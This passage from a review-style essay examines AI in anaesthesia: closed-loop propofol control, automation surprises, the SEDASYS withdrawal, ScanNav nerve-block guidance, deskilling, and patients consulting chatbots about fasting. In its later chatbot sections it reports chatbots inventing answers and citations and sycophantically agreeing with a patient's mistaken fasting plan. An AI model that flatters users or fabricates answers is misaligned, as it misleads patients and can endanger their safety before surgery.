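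A learned controller is harder to predict than a fixed formula, because an engineer can calculate the formula's response to any series of readings. Zarei and Torgerson (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning*, describe controllers that develop a dosing policy by trial and error. In training, one received high scores for keeping the index on target and strongly negative scores for exceeding 12 mg/kg per hour or causing low blood pressure in a simulated patient.

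The review reports that learned controllers stayed closer to the target than PID controllers, but researchers tested most of them in simulations or on past records. The review is also a weak basis for the comparison because its 26 included studies contain several reviews, which its own criteria excluded. A simulated patient has only the faults its programmers thought of. If electrodes never come loose in training, good results there do not show what the controller will do when one comes loose in theatre.

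### When the reading is wrong

Suppose electrical interference adds 15 points to the index. The patient's true figure is 50, which is the target, but the monitor shows 65. The controller gives more propofol until the monitor shows 50. The true figure is then 35, and the patient is too deeply anaesthetised. Propofol relaxes the blood vessels, so her blood pressure falls.

The index now looks perfect and no alarm sounds. The only clues are the falling blood pressure and a pump rate that has risen for no obvious reason. An anaesthetist who misses this rise because nothing flagged it makes an omission error. If she treats the low pressure with a vasopressor, the pressure may recover, giving her even less reason to look for the cause.

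The same fault can produce an *automation surprise*, in which a machine does something its supervisor did not expect because she misunderstands its state. When the interference stops, the displayed value drops to 35 and the controller cuts the propofol sharply. If the anaesthetist missed the earlier rise, she may think the pump has failed and give more propofol by hand to a patient who already has too much.

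A leaking drip looks similar at first but needs the opposite response:

| | False high reading | Propofol leaking outside the vein |
|---|---|---|
| Index at first | Rises | Rises |
| Pump | Gives more | Gives more |
| Index later | Returns to target | Stays high |
| Blood pressure | Falls | Often rises |
| True state | Too deep | Too light, perhaps awake |
| Response | Reduce the dose and check the electrodes | Restore the line or give the drug another way |

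Such delivery failures happen with ordinary pumps too. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness*, cite two patients who were aware during surgery after a pump malfunctioned without an alarm. In another case, staff realised from a brain monitor and the patient's tears that anaesthesia was too light, and traced the fault to a badly positioned syringe clip. A pump may also give no alarm when the drug leaks into the tissue around the vein, because the pressure in the line can stay below the alarm threshold. Surgical drapes often cover the drip, so the anaesthetist may have to ask the surgeon to pause before she can inspect it.

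### Losing track of the patient

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the loss of awareness and readiness in someone supervising an automated process. An anaesthetist who adjusts propofol by hand learns how the patient responds to it. If an automated controller has made every adjustment for two hours, she has to learn this when something goes wrong.

Intensive care staff described the problem in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022). In 2019, the researchers interviewed 26 people (13 hospital staff, five technology developers, four regulators and four former patients) about a hypothetical AI-based infusion pump. The most advanced version would measure blood sugar continuously and adjust insulin by itself within set limits.

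One nurse doubted that the automated pump would save more than a few seconds, because she checked and adjusted her pumps while assessing the patient anyway. Automating the adjustment would remove one of her reasons to go to the bedside. Another member of staff worried that colleagues would see the pump running and assume all was well. A developer compared supervising the pump to monitoring a nuclear power plant from a control room, which requires different training from operating a pump.

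A staff member also described a patient whose blood sugar stays high while the pump gives more and more insulin, and asked, "At what point does it say, there's something really not happening right here?" The same problem arises when propofol leaks outside a vein. A maximum dose limits the harm from a false reading, but it does not alert anyone that the drug isn't working. An alarm that sounds when the dose rises without the expected response would be more useful.

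Participants wanted alerts, feedback on what the pump was doing and a manual override. But more alerts could make matters worse. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that one intensive care professional may hear over 1,000 alarms in a shift. The interviews were about a device that nobody had used, so they show which problems staff expected but not how often those problems would occur. The only anaesthetist among the participants was a trainee.

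### What trials of closed loops have measured

Trials in patients show that closed loops control the index well. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* compared automatic control with anaesthetists who adjusted propofol by hand using the same index. The index was between 40 and 60 for 84.1% of the time under automatic control and 79.9% under manual control. That difference would be about five minutes in a two-hour operation. Episodes of excessively deep anaesthesia were also less common under automatic control.

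*Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* found a similar advantage in a randomised trial of 119 children aged one to six. The system changed the propofol dose more often than the anaesthetists did, which may explain much of its advantage.

Both trials used the same index to guide the controller and to assess its control. In the interference example, all the time that the display showed 50 would count as adequate anaesthesia, although the patient was too deeply anaesthetised. Time in range is therefore good evidence of control when the sensor works, but it cannot show when the sensor is wrong.

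These trials compared two ways of adjusting a dose and were not designed to test whether a supervisor could take over after a failure. To test that, researchers would have to introduce a fault, probably in a simulator, and measure how long the anaesthetist took to notice it, identify it and correct the dose. They would also need a comparison group of anaesthetists who had been adjusting the drug by hand, because they might miss the fault too.

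*A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation*, a small pilot study, hints at how often people may have to step in. Automatic control was active for an average of 93% of the time with one controller and 99% with another. Cases with the first controller lasted about 339 minutes, so it was off for roughly 24 minutes in an average case. These percentages do not show why control was off or how well staff managed without it.

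### The rise and withdrawal of SEDASYS

SEDASYS was an automated sedation system that reached the American market but failed there. Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, designed it so that a nurse or doctor without anaesthetic training could give propofol during a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper gut. It monitored breathing, oxygen, blood pressure and heart rhythm, and tested whether the patient still responded to sounds.

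An FDA advisory panel supported approving the Sedasys sedation system if its label required a three-person team, according to Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System*. The FDA still refused approval in 2010, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the refusal, according to Becker's ASC Review's *J&J’s Ethicon Endo-Surgery Receives Canadian, European Approval for Computer-Assisted Sedation System*. The FDA reversed its decision in May 2013, but only for minimal to moderate sedation of healthy patients having routine procedures.

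According to an FDA document, SEDASYS halted propofol delivery if a patient stopped breathing or their oxygen fell too low, and the clinician had to restart it by hand. Stopping is usually safer under light sedation, because the patient becomes more alert as the drug wears off. The same rule would be a poor one for general anaesthesia, where a patient who has received a muscle relaxant could wake up unable to move or speak.

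*Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* cites a randomised trial in which 5.8% of patients had adverse events with SEDASYS, compared with 8.7% under conventional sedation. Patients sedated with SEDASYS also had smaller and shorter falls in oxygen levels. But the comparison group received a benzodiazepine and an opioid, not propofol from an anaesthetist, so the trial could not show whether SEDASYS was as safe as the anaesthetist it would replace. The review groups SEDASYS with machine-learning systems, although the oxygen and alarm rules in the FDA document are fixed thresholds.

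Anaesthesiologists argued that a machine could not match a trained professional's care. They stood to lose work, but they also had a specific clinical objection. *Robotic Anesthesia* noted that the device could not adjust sedation for discomfort expected at particular points in a procedure. An anaesthetist can deepen sedation shortly before a painful step, while a feedback system has to wait for the patient to react.

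SEDASYS went on sale in October 2014 and was off the market by March 2016. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* lists a lack of demand, professional opposition and the small number of permitted procedures as causes. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) put the cost of sedation with the machine at $150 to $200 per procedure, compared with $2,000 for conventional care. But a clinic that also treated sicker patients would still have needed an anaesthesia provider for them, which would have reduced the saving.

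Ethicon denied that safety played a part in the withdrawal of SEDASYS, and Gapinski (2016) blames poor sales forecasts and the way insurers paid for sedation. SEDASYS had a Class 1 recall, the FDA's most serious category, in May 2015, after disinfectants not listed in the instructions damaged the control unit's plastic. The recall did not involve a dosing fault, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that automated sedation harms patients. It does contradict the claim in *Robotic Anesthesia* that only regulatory hurdles stood in the way of such systems, since SEDASYS cleared those hurdles and still failed.

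### How a wrong colour can guide a needle

In a nerve block the anaesthetist controls the needle, but software can influence where she puts it. ScanNav was trained on more than 800,000 ultrasound images, each paired with a copy that had the structures coloured in. On a second screen, it displays the anaesthetist's scan with the structures coloured. For a block just above the collarbone, nerves are yellow, the artery is red, the first rib is blue and the lining of the lung is purple.

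The anaesthetist steers the needle towards the nerve, shown in yellow, and away from the arteries, shown in red, and the lung lining, shown in purple. If the software colours muscle yellow, she may inject there and the block will fail. If it draws the purple area too deep, she may push the needle into the lung lining while the screen shows a safe gap. If it leaves an artery uncoloured, she may inject local anaesthetic into the bloodstream, which can cause seizures or stop the heart.

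She can check a structure by following it along its length or by switching on a mode that shows blood flow. Beginners are probably less likely than experts to spot a wrong colour, as in the image-reading studies described earlier.

The 93.5% accuracy figure given earlier comes from *Assistive artificial intelligence for ultrasound image interpretation in regional anaesthesia* (Bowness, Burckett-St Laurent and colleagues, 2022). Four experts scanned 40 healthy volunteers, the researchers added the colours to the recordings, and three other experts judged each scan. Of the 1,624 structures on which the judges reached a majority view, the software coloured the wrong place for 48 (3.0%) and missed 57 (3.5%). The abstract swaps these two error rates.

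The error rate varied by block. In the suprainguinal fascia iliaca block, near the hip, the software coloured the wrong place for 33 of 151 structures (21.9%). Across the other blocks, that rate was about 1%. In the erector spinae block, beside the spine, the software missed 17 of 152 structures (11.2%). A user who knows only the overall accuracy would trust the colours too much in both blocks.

The experts also judged whether the colours would change the risk of a complication:

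| Risk | Scans | Colours would reduce it | Colours would increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve injury | 480 | 62.9% | 1.7% |
| Local anaesthetic in the bloodstream | 400 | 86.2% | 1.2% |
| Punctured lung lining | 160 | 76.2% | 0% |
| Punctured abdominal lining | 80 | 82.5% | 1.2% |
| Failed block | 720 | 81.2% | 1.8% |

These ratings are opinions about videos, and the fascia iliaca results give a reason to doubt them. Despite the 33 misplaced colours, the experts thought the software would reduce the risk of failure in 78 of the 80 fascia iliaca scans and increase it in only one. The misplacements may have been harmless, or the experts may have underrated the effect of a wrong colour on someone less skilled than themselves. The experts could also pause and replay each video, which an anaesthetist performing a block cannot do.

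### Scanning with and without the colours

Bowness, Macfarlane and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the impact of assistive artificial intelligence on ultrasound scanning*, studied 21 anaesthetists who were not experts in nerve blocks, 14 of them trainees. After a two-hour lesson, the anaesthetists scanned volunteers for six blocks. Each used ScanNav for half of the scans.

| | With ScanNav | Without ScanNav |
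|---|---|---|
| Correct view of the block | 56 of 62 (90%) | 47 of 62 (76%) |
| Structures correctly identified | 188 of 212 (89%) | 161 of 208 (77%) |
| Average scanning time | 76 seconds | 75 seconds |

The colours roughly halved the share of structures that participants got wrong, without slowing them down. However, nobody inserted a needle, and the assessors knew when a participant was using the device, which may have made their judgements more generous. The maker of ScanNav funded both studies by Bowness's team, and its employees were among the authors.

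Participants using ScanNav still misidentified 24 structures. The published totals do not separate errors participants made despite correct colours from errors they copied from the software. A test of automation bias needs that distinction, and a future study could make it by deliberately showing wrong colours on some scans of volunteers, without inserting a needle.

Two more recent studies followed trainees for longer. *Artificial intelligence in anesthesiology education* describes a randomised study by Kowa and colleagues in which junior anaesthetists still obtained better views with ScanNav two months later. The device was still helping them, but this doesn't show that they had learned to scan without it. In the other study, 40 residents at one hospital practised a block behind the knee on mannequins and a simulator, with or without AI assistance. During their first month of clinical practice,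 fewer patients treated by the AI-trained residents reported tingling or other abnormal sensations, and these residents scored higher on their assessments. This is better evidence of learning, although it covers only one fairly simple block and one month of practice.

### Whether skills decline

*Artificial intelligence in anesthesiology education* names loss of skill as a risk. Staff told Sujan and colleagues in interviews that they had seen co-workers' skills deteriorate after earlier systems arrived. Both are reasons to investigate, but neither is a measurement of skill loss.

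The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the video. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

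The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have contributed. It also covered only September 2021 to March 2022 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*). Doctors who had become used to prompts may have searched less carefully without them but still been able to find the growths. Less careful searching would be just as bad for the patient as a lost skill, but much easier to reverse.

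Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The figures show how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
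|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. But the confidence intervals include a fall of about five percentage points in either group, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. Any effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, although the two studies also counted different kinds of growth.

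In both colonoscopy and ultrasound-guided blocks, the doctor searches a moving image while software marks it, so a similar effect on scanning during blocks is plausible. Colonoscopy is a weaker guide to closed-loop anaesthesia, because a doctor with AI prompts still performs every colonoscopy, while an anaesthetist with a closed loop may go for weeks without adjusting propofol by hand. To find out whether this lack of practice matters, researchers would need to test anaesthetists' manual control before they start using the system and again after months of supervising it, including in a case where the sensor fails.

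## When patients ask a chatbot about their anaesthetic

When a patient asks a chatbot about an anaesthetic, usually no clinician is present to correct the answer. Werry and colleagues point out that some patients have no chance to speak to an anaesthetist before the day of surgery. A mistake may therefore go unnoticed until the patient arrives at the hospital, when it is too late to follow the correct fasting instructions.

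It is unclear how many surgical patients ask a chatbot about their anaesthetic. In a 2025 podcast episode, the Royal College of Anaesthetists discussed the subject with two anaesthetists and the chair of its patient group. One of the anaesthetists, Maya Sussman, had interviewed patients who had recently had surgery, and none of them had used AI to look up information about it. But she mainly interviewed people over 65, and the college had recruited many of them through its own website. Younger patients, or those who never visit that website, may behave differently.

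### A correct answer that is wrong for the patient

In this invented example, a 58-year-old woman is due to have a knee replacement at 10 a.m. on Tuesday. She injects semaglutide once a week to lose weight, and her doctor raised the dose two weeks ago. She also takes an anticoagulant, which makes blood clot less easily, for an irregular heartbeat. Her only question to a chatbot is when she should stop eating before the operation.

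The chatbot replies that she should eat nothing for six hours before surgery and may drink clear fluids until two hours before. This matches the standard fast described in *GLP-1 receptor agonists*, guidance from the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists (ANZCA). She could therefore eat until 4 a.m. and drink water until 8 a.m. She has dinner at 7 p.m. on Monday and thinks she has been careful.

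Semaglutide is a GLP-1 receptor agonist, a type of diabetes and weight-loss drug that slows how quickly the stomach empties. If food is still in her stomach when she loses consciousness, it can come back up and enter her lungs. This is called aspiration and can be fatal. According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *GLP-1 Agonist Medications for Diabetes or Weight Loss* (2025), an anaesthetist may tell a patient on such a drug to avoid solid food for 24 hours. In that case, the woman should have stopped eating solid food by 10 a.m. on Monday, nine hours before her dinner.

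According to the same page, slow emptying is more likely while the dose is going up, which usually takes four to eight weeks, and it is best to wait until this phase is over. She would therefore have done better to ask whether to have the operation on Tuesday at all. The chatbot had no reason to raise this, because she had not mentioned the drug.

HealthDay's *Pulmonary Aspiration, Regurgitation Under Anesthesia More Likely With GLP-1 RAs* (2026) describes a study of 47,039 UK patients, 2.9% of whom reported taking a GLP-1 drug. Aspiration or regurgitation occurred in 1.41% of these patients, only about 19 people, and in 0.12% of the others. People who take these drugs often have diabetes or obesity, which can also slow the stomach, so the drug does not explain the whole difference. An anaesthetist would still want to know that a patient takes one.

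A chatbot that did know about the semaglutide would still face conflicting guidance:

| Guidance | Solid food | Clear fluids |
|---|---|---|
| American Society of Anesthesiologists | Anaesthetist may advise none for 24 hours | Allowed until two hours before |
| ANZCA | None from waking on the day before | Unlimited the day before, small amounts in the last six hours, none in the last two |
| UK consensus | No data on whether longer fasting is safe or works; assess each patient's risk | No separate extension |
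| US consensus from 2025 | None for 24 hours if the patient has no significant stomach symptoms | None in the last four hours, and no sugary ones in the last eight |

The UK entry comes from *Elective peri‐operative management of adults taking glucagon‐like peptide‐1 receptor agonists* (El‐Boghdadly, Dhesi and colleagues, 2025), and the last entry comes from a summary in the trade magazine OR Manager. A patient who drinks water three hours before surgery would follow the first two sets of guidance but break the fourth. She can safely follow only the instruction from the hospital that will anaesthetise her.

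Advice about the drug itself has also changed. *Non-insulin diabetes medicines* reports that the American society recommended in June 2023 that patients skip weekly injections in the week before surgery, then reversed this in October 2024. American, British and Australasian guidance now advises most patients to continue. But NDTV's *On Ozempic Or Wegovy?* still lists stopping weekly injections several days before surgery among the society's recommendations. A chatbot trained on such pages, or one that finds them in a search, may repeat the old advice.

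Missing one injection would do little to empty her stomach. El‐Boghdadly and colleagues explain that someone who takes 1 mg of semaglutide a week and stops for one week still has as much in the blood as someone who takes 0.5 mg every week. For a patient with diabetes, stopping could also raise blood sugar, which carries risks during surgery.

The anticoagulant is a separate problem that is unlikely to come up when she asks about food. She may bleed more than usual if she takes it too close to surgery, or form a clot if she stops too early. The timing matters especially if the anaesthetist plans a spinal injection, because bleeding around the spinal cord can cause paralysis. The right date for her last dose depends on the drug, how well her kidneys work, the operation and the type of anaesthetic. Even if she tells the chatbot that she takes an anticoagulant, it should send her to the surgical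 team for that date instead of giving a general one.

### Where the exchange can fail

The woman's first difficulty is that she doesn't know which facts matter. She thinks of semaglutide as a weight-loss treatment and doesn't connect it with her anaesthetic. A clinician would ask about her medicines before answering, but a chatbot may answer a simple question immediately.

The way she words the question also limits the answer. The chatbot is likely to answer "When should I stop eating?" with a number of hours. If she asked what could make the usual fasting rules unsafe for her, it would be more likely to list drugs that slow stomach emptying, and she might recognise one she takes.

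The answer may be wrong, out of date or from another country. In the podcast, Sussman noted that chatbots tend to make up an answer when they should indicate that they don't have one, and have cited scientific articles that do not exist. Patients may find these hallucinations hard to detect.

Even a good answer can lead a patient to do the wrong thing. A patient told to fast for 24 hours may stop drinking as well as eating, although American and Australasian guidance both allow clear fluids for most of that time. If she uses insulin, a day of clear fluids could upset her blood sugar, because most of the carbohydrate in them is simple sugar. ANZCA recommends that such patients get advice from their diabetes specialist first.

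The anaesthetist is the last person who can catch the mistake. If she asks on Tuesday morning when the patient last ate, "seven o'clock last night" sounds reassuring. If she also asks about weight-loss injections, she can check the stomach with ultrasound. When the scan shows food or is unclear, the American society says the team can either postpone or go ahead with general anaesthesia under full-stomach precautions, which can cause more drug side effects. Both are safer than proceeding without knowing what is in the stomach, but the patient could have avoided them with better advice on Sunday.

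Small failure rates at these steps add up. Suppose that disclosure, wording, answer and action each go right in 90% of conversations, independently of one another. All four would go right in about 66% of conversations (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Of 100 patients, about 34 would arrive for their anaesthetic after at least one failure, and if the anaesthetist caught half of these cases, about 17 would be missed. Many of these failures would be harmless. But a study that graded only the chatbot's answers would report a success rate of 90%.

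### How experts rate the answers

Most studies of preoperative chatbots grade only the answers. Werry and colleagues took ten questions from the websites of professional societies, with help from former patients, and put them to GPT-4-turbo in March and April 2024. They sent the answers to 147 anaesthetists and trainees in a Canadian department, and 26 completed the survey. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), the average ratings for correctness, completeness and coherence ranged from 3.4 to 3.9. Only 16% of correctness ratings were "excellent".

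Average ratings can hide disagreement about a particular answer, and one seriously misleading answer may matter more to a patient than nine good ones. Three of the 26 raters gave the answer to "Why can't I eat or drink before surgery?" a poor rating for correctness, and three gave the same rating to the answer about waking up during the operation.

The researchers also tested whether the chatbot gave consistent answers. They entered four of the questions with five different introductions, four times each, and scored the parts of every answer against material from the professional societies. Consistency was between 0.42 and 0.65, below the 0.75 they had set as the threshold for good. This statistic describes the average of several answers, so the answers any two patients receive may agree less than it suggests. But it can also be low when all the answers are good, because it depends on some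 parts scoring reliably better than others. The result suggests that answers will vary, but it does not show how often the variation would matter to a patient.

In October 2025, Şahin, Gürler Balta and colleagues put 30 questions in Turkish to ChatGPT (running GPT-4.1), Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok for *Artificial Intelligence as a Support Tool for Preoperative Patient Education in Anesthesiology* (2026). Five professors of anaesthesiology rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. ChatGPT scored best overall, and Gemini scored best for accuracy. ChatGPT also scored higher for safety than every other chatbot except Gemini. The ranking changed with the subject. Grok, for example, did markedly worse on general anaesthesia than on nerve blocks.

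Companies have replaced these models since the two studies, so the scores and rankings are now mainly of historical interest. But the design Şahin and colleagues used has a limitation that will apply to newer models too. They left out requests for individual diagnoses or prescriptions and asked every question in a new conversation. This made the comparison fair, but it excluded questions whose answers depend on facts about the patient, which is where the woman with the knee replacement gets into trouble. The professors also judged how understandable the answers were, though they are poorly placed to know how a worried patient would understand them.

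Orthopaedic research suggests that chatbots can match clinicians on routine questions. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, cites one comparison in which raters judged 73.3% of both ChatGPT's and nurses' answers appropriate. In another, the figures were 95.0% for ChatGPT and 93.3% for nurses. A nurse on the telephone, however, can ask what medicines the patient takes before answering.

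### When members of the public do the asking

The best evidence that good answers are not enough comes from outside anaesthesia. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) reported a randomised experiment in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. It included 1,298 UK adults and ten medical scenarios written by physicians, according to Adlam's *LLM chatbots look smart in tests*. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual sources.

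The models did well on their own but much worse when members of the public used them. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* contrasts the results with the near-perfect scores that models such as GPT-4o get on medical knowledge tests. An exam question contains all the relevant facts and usually nothing misleading. In a conversation, the user has to decide what to type and then pick out the important part of the reply.

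To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. Thirty conversations are too few to measure how much each problem contributed. The researchers concluded that the models were not ready for direct patient care, and that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations predict how real users will fare.

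A high expert rating for a chatbot's answer about fasting is therefore weak evidence that patients will fast safely. The woman who doesn't mention her semaglutide makes the same kind of mistake as the participants who gave incomplete information. A hospital evaluating a preoperative chatbot would do better to give volunteers a description of a patient, let them ask their own questions and record what they would then do.

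The experiment did not test preoperative advice, and its participants worked through scenarios instead of asking about their own health. Real patients could do better or worse. They may not remember every tablet they take, whereas the participants had the important facts written in front of them. But patients also know their own history better than a scenario they have just read, and have more reason to ask again if an answer seems odd. The three models are also old by now. A newer one might ask about medicines before answering, which would help patients disclose them, but confirming this would take another experiment with real users.

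### Trials with surgical patients

Several trials have involved patients waiting for surgery, and most of them measured anxiety. The trial closest to anaesthetic practice compared ChatGPT-3.5 with education from an anaesthesia nurse for adults about to have a general anaesthetic. *Advancing a Hybrid Decision-Making Model in Anesthesiology* reports that overall anxiety did not differ between the groups but changed differently over time (P = 0.015). The review interprets this as a benefit of the chatbot, which is a generous reading. The lack of an overall difference also does not prove that the chatbot was as good as the nurse, and the review mentions occasional inaccuracies in the chatbot's answers.

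In *Comparison of preoperative education by artificial intelligence versus traditional physicians*, researchers randomly assigned 75 patients awaiting surgery for urinary stones to ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot or a urologist. Everyone had a standard consultation 12 hours before the operation. Patients in the chatbot groups then had 30 minutes to ask the chatbot questions, while the others had another session with the urologist. Anxiety fell after these sessions, but the standard consultation could have caused part of the fall. With 25 patients in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate difference between a chatbot and a urologist.

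*ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, a pilot trial, had a more favourable result. The researchers randomised 60 patients between April and July 2023, and 55 completed the study. In one group, doctors used ChatGPT 4.0 to help answer patients' questions before they consented to surgery, and remained responsible for explaining the answers. Afterwards, anxiety scores on a standard hospital questionnaire averaged 10.48 with ChatGPT and 12.75 without it (P = 0.04). On the fifth day after surgery, they averaged 8.33 and 10.71. The trial supports the use of a chatbot by doctors, which is much safer than patients using one alone at home.

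Dental research offers weaker support. *Evaluating the effectiveness of an artificial intelligence–based chatbot for reducing dental anxiety* found that adults were less anxious shortly after using a chatbot than before. The authors acknowledge that this design cannot show that the chatbot caused the change.

Lower anxiety is valuable in itself, but it does not measure safety. The woman with the knee replacement would probably feel calmer after a clear answer about fasting, even though the answer was wrong for her. None of these trials tested whether patients told a chatbot about all their medicines, or whether a chatbot could take an adequate history before an anaesthetic. A trial could test both by comparing what patients told the chatbot with what a pharmacist found in their records. It could also count how many patients arrived correctly fasted.

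### Trust, flattery and attachment

Patients can judge a chatbot most easily on subjects they already understand. Jenny Westaway, who chairs the college's patient group, said in the podcast that when she searches for something in her own field, she can see that the AI summary has got things wrong. She worried that it would also get her own risks under anaesthesia wrong, and that she would not be able to spot the errors. Some members of the public told Sussman that they use chatbots only for things they already know about. This is cautious, but it excludes most questions a patient would have about an anaesthetic.

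Other people trust chatbots too much. Doctors in the United States reported in 2025 that a man developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT and replacing his table salt with sodium bromide. The case was unrelated to surgery, and a single report can show that this kind of harm happens, but not how often.

A chatbot may also agree with a patient who is mistaken, a tendency known as sycophancy. Westaway gave the example of a chatbot that praises a patient's question and tells her she is on the right lines when she is not. Suppose the woman writes, "My operation isn't until ten, so a slice of toast at three in the morning is fine, isn't it?" Her wording invites a yes, and that answer would fit the standard six-hour fast. She could reduce the problem by asking neutrally what she may eat the day before, but a patient who wants reassurance is unlikely to think of that.

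Some patients may become attached to a chatbot, the emotional form of disrupted interaction that Luckscheiter and colleagues describe. Sussman imagined a patient who is worried about an operation and talks every week to a chatbot whose replies are tolerant, accepting and apparently kind. On the morning of surgery, an anaesthetist she has never met contradicts the chatbot. The anaesthetist may have only a few minutes to win her confidence after she has spent weeks talking to it. If she believes the chatbot, she may refuse a safer anaesthetic or keep quiet about what she ate.

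This worry is plausible but so far unproven. The college's discussions with patients were small and largely theoretical, and neither Sussman nor Westaway described a real patient who had trusted a chatbot over an anaesthetist. To measure the effect, researchers could record what patients believe before they meet the anaesthetist and how often they change their minds when the anaesthetist disagrees with the chatbot.

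### What patients gain

A chatbot's greatest advantage over a clinic appointment is time. Westaway said that patients could ask as many questions as they liked without feeling pressured, then use the appointment for what mattered most to them. A chatbot may also help patients who would otherwise get no answer. One man told Sussman that he had felt unsupported by clinicians during a major decision several years earlier, and that a chatbot would at least have let him inform himself.

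Patients may also benefit from being able to keep asking a chatbot for a simpler explanation until they understand it. The first answer may still be too hard to read, as Werry and colleagues list poor readability among ChatGPT's known limitations. Chatbots can also answer in languages that the hospital's leaflets do not cover. Şahin and colleagues showed that five chatbots could answer questions about anaesthesia in Turkish, but did not compare the answers with English ones. A patient who relies on translation is less able to check the answer against another source, and may find it harder to tell the anaesthetist about it.

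The Royal College of Anaesthetists has a chatbot that searches only its own guidelines for anaesthetic services, and the podcast's speakers were interested in a similar one for the College's patient leaflets. Patients and clinicians write these leaflets together, and an outside body accredits them. A leaflet chatbot would be much less likely to repeat withdrawn American advice to a British patient. But it would not solve the problem of disclosure. If the woman asked only when to stop eating, it could find the correct leaflet and still give her the standard fast.

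Patients told Sussman that they did not want a chatbot to replace existing leaflets and videos, or time with a person. They feared that a hospital might offer a chatbot and then cut a 30-minute conversation with an anaesthetist to five minutes. The cut would remove the main opportunity to correct the chatbot's mistakes. It would also be hardest on people without a suitable device or internet access, who would lose time with the anaesthetist and be unable to use the chatbot.

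Sussman advised anaesthetists not to shut down a patient who mentions ChatGPT, because the patient is trying to take some control at a stressful time. Westaway added that false information can be a sign of worry and a chance to start a better conversation. A patient who expects a scolding may also not mention that a chatbot told her to skip an injection or stop her anticoagulant. An anaesthetist who asks every patient, without disapproval, whether they have looked anything up or changed any medicines as a result is more likely to hear about it before the anaesthetic starts.

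Patients can also choose questions for which a general answer is safe. If the woman had asked what to tell her anaesthetist before the operation, almost any competent reply would have included advice to list all her medicines. She could then have taken the list to the preoperative clinic, where a nurse would have seen both the semaglutide and the anticoagulant in time to plan for them.

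## What patients and colleagues are told when AI is used

Most AI in the operating theatre gives its advice while the patient is unconscious. She can't ask why she has just received ephedrine, as she could ask a family doctor who looked at a screen and changed her prescription. If she is to have any say in whether AI is used, someone has to tell her beforehand, because an explanation afterwards may be honest and useful but comes too late for her to refuse.

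ANZCA's *PS26(A)BP Position statement on informed consent for anaesthesia or sedation Background Paper* notes that anaesthetists already have to give patients a lot of information before surgery, often in poor circumstances, and raises the question of whether the information helps them.

Many patients also don't see the anaesthetic as something they choose. Most of the 20 people interviewed for *Autonomous patient consent for anaesthesia without preoperative consultation* thought separate consent for anaesthesia was unnecessary because the operation could not happen without it. Sixteen would have consented after reading one page of general information. If a hospital also asked these patients to consent to software, most would probably agree, but that would not show they had thought about it.

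### What patients say about AI in general

Saasouh, Ghanem and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of patient and physician sentiment on artificial intelligence use*, surveyed random internet users in the United States between January and March 2024. The 382 physicians and 760 "patients" identified themselves as such online. The "patients" were people who did not work in healthcare, whether or not they were receiving treatment. Both groups answered three questions: how comfortable they were with relying on AI to support medical decisions, how much they trusted it compared with human physicians, and how it would affect the physician-patient relationship.

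Physicians most often chose "extremely comfortable" and patients "quite comfortable". About 30% of each group put most trust in humans and AI working together. Expectations of how AI would affect the relationship were spread fairly evenly, from strengthening it a lot to weakening it a lot. The two groups did not differ significantly overall on any of the questions. Saasouh and colleagues report that each category of discomfort received about 10% of answers or fewer, but a seven-point scale has three of these categories, so almost 30% of a group could have been uncomfortable.

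The survey appeared in an anaesthesia journal, but none of its questions concerned anaesthesia and only 12 of the physicians were anaesthesiologists. The published results do not support its conclusion that younger patients are more accepting, because no result compares patients by age. Nobody could check who the respondents were, and three of the self-described physicians were under 25. The lead author also founded a company that co-owns the survey platform.

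Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed hospital patients for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*. Staff at 74 hospitals in 43 countries handed out paper questionnaires in 2023, and 13,806 patients replied. Of these, 57.6% had a positive general view of AI in medicine. But 61.8% feared that it would reduce contact between doctors and patients, and 70.2% preferred an AI that could explain its decisions, even if it was somewhat less accurate.

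Patients' answers depended heavily on whether they were asked what they would trust or what they would choose. When Busch and colleagues asked whether they would trust a highly accurate AI to make vital decisions for them, 42.9% said yes. When patients had to choose how a doctor and an equally accurate AI should reach a diagnosis, only 4.4% wanted the AI to do it alone, and 72.9% wanted both involved with the doctor making the final decision.

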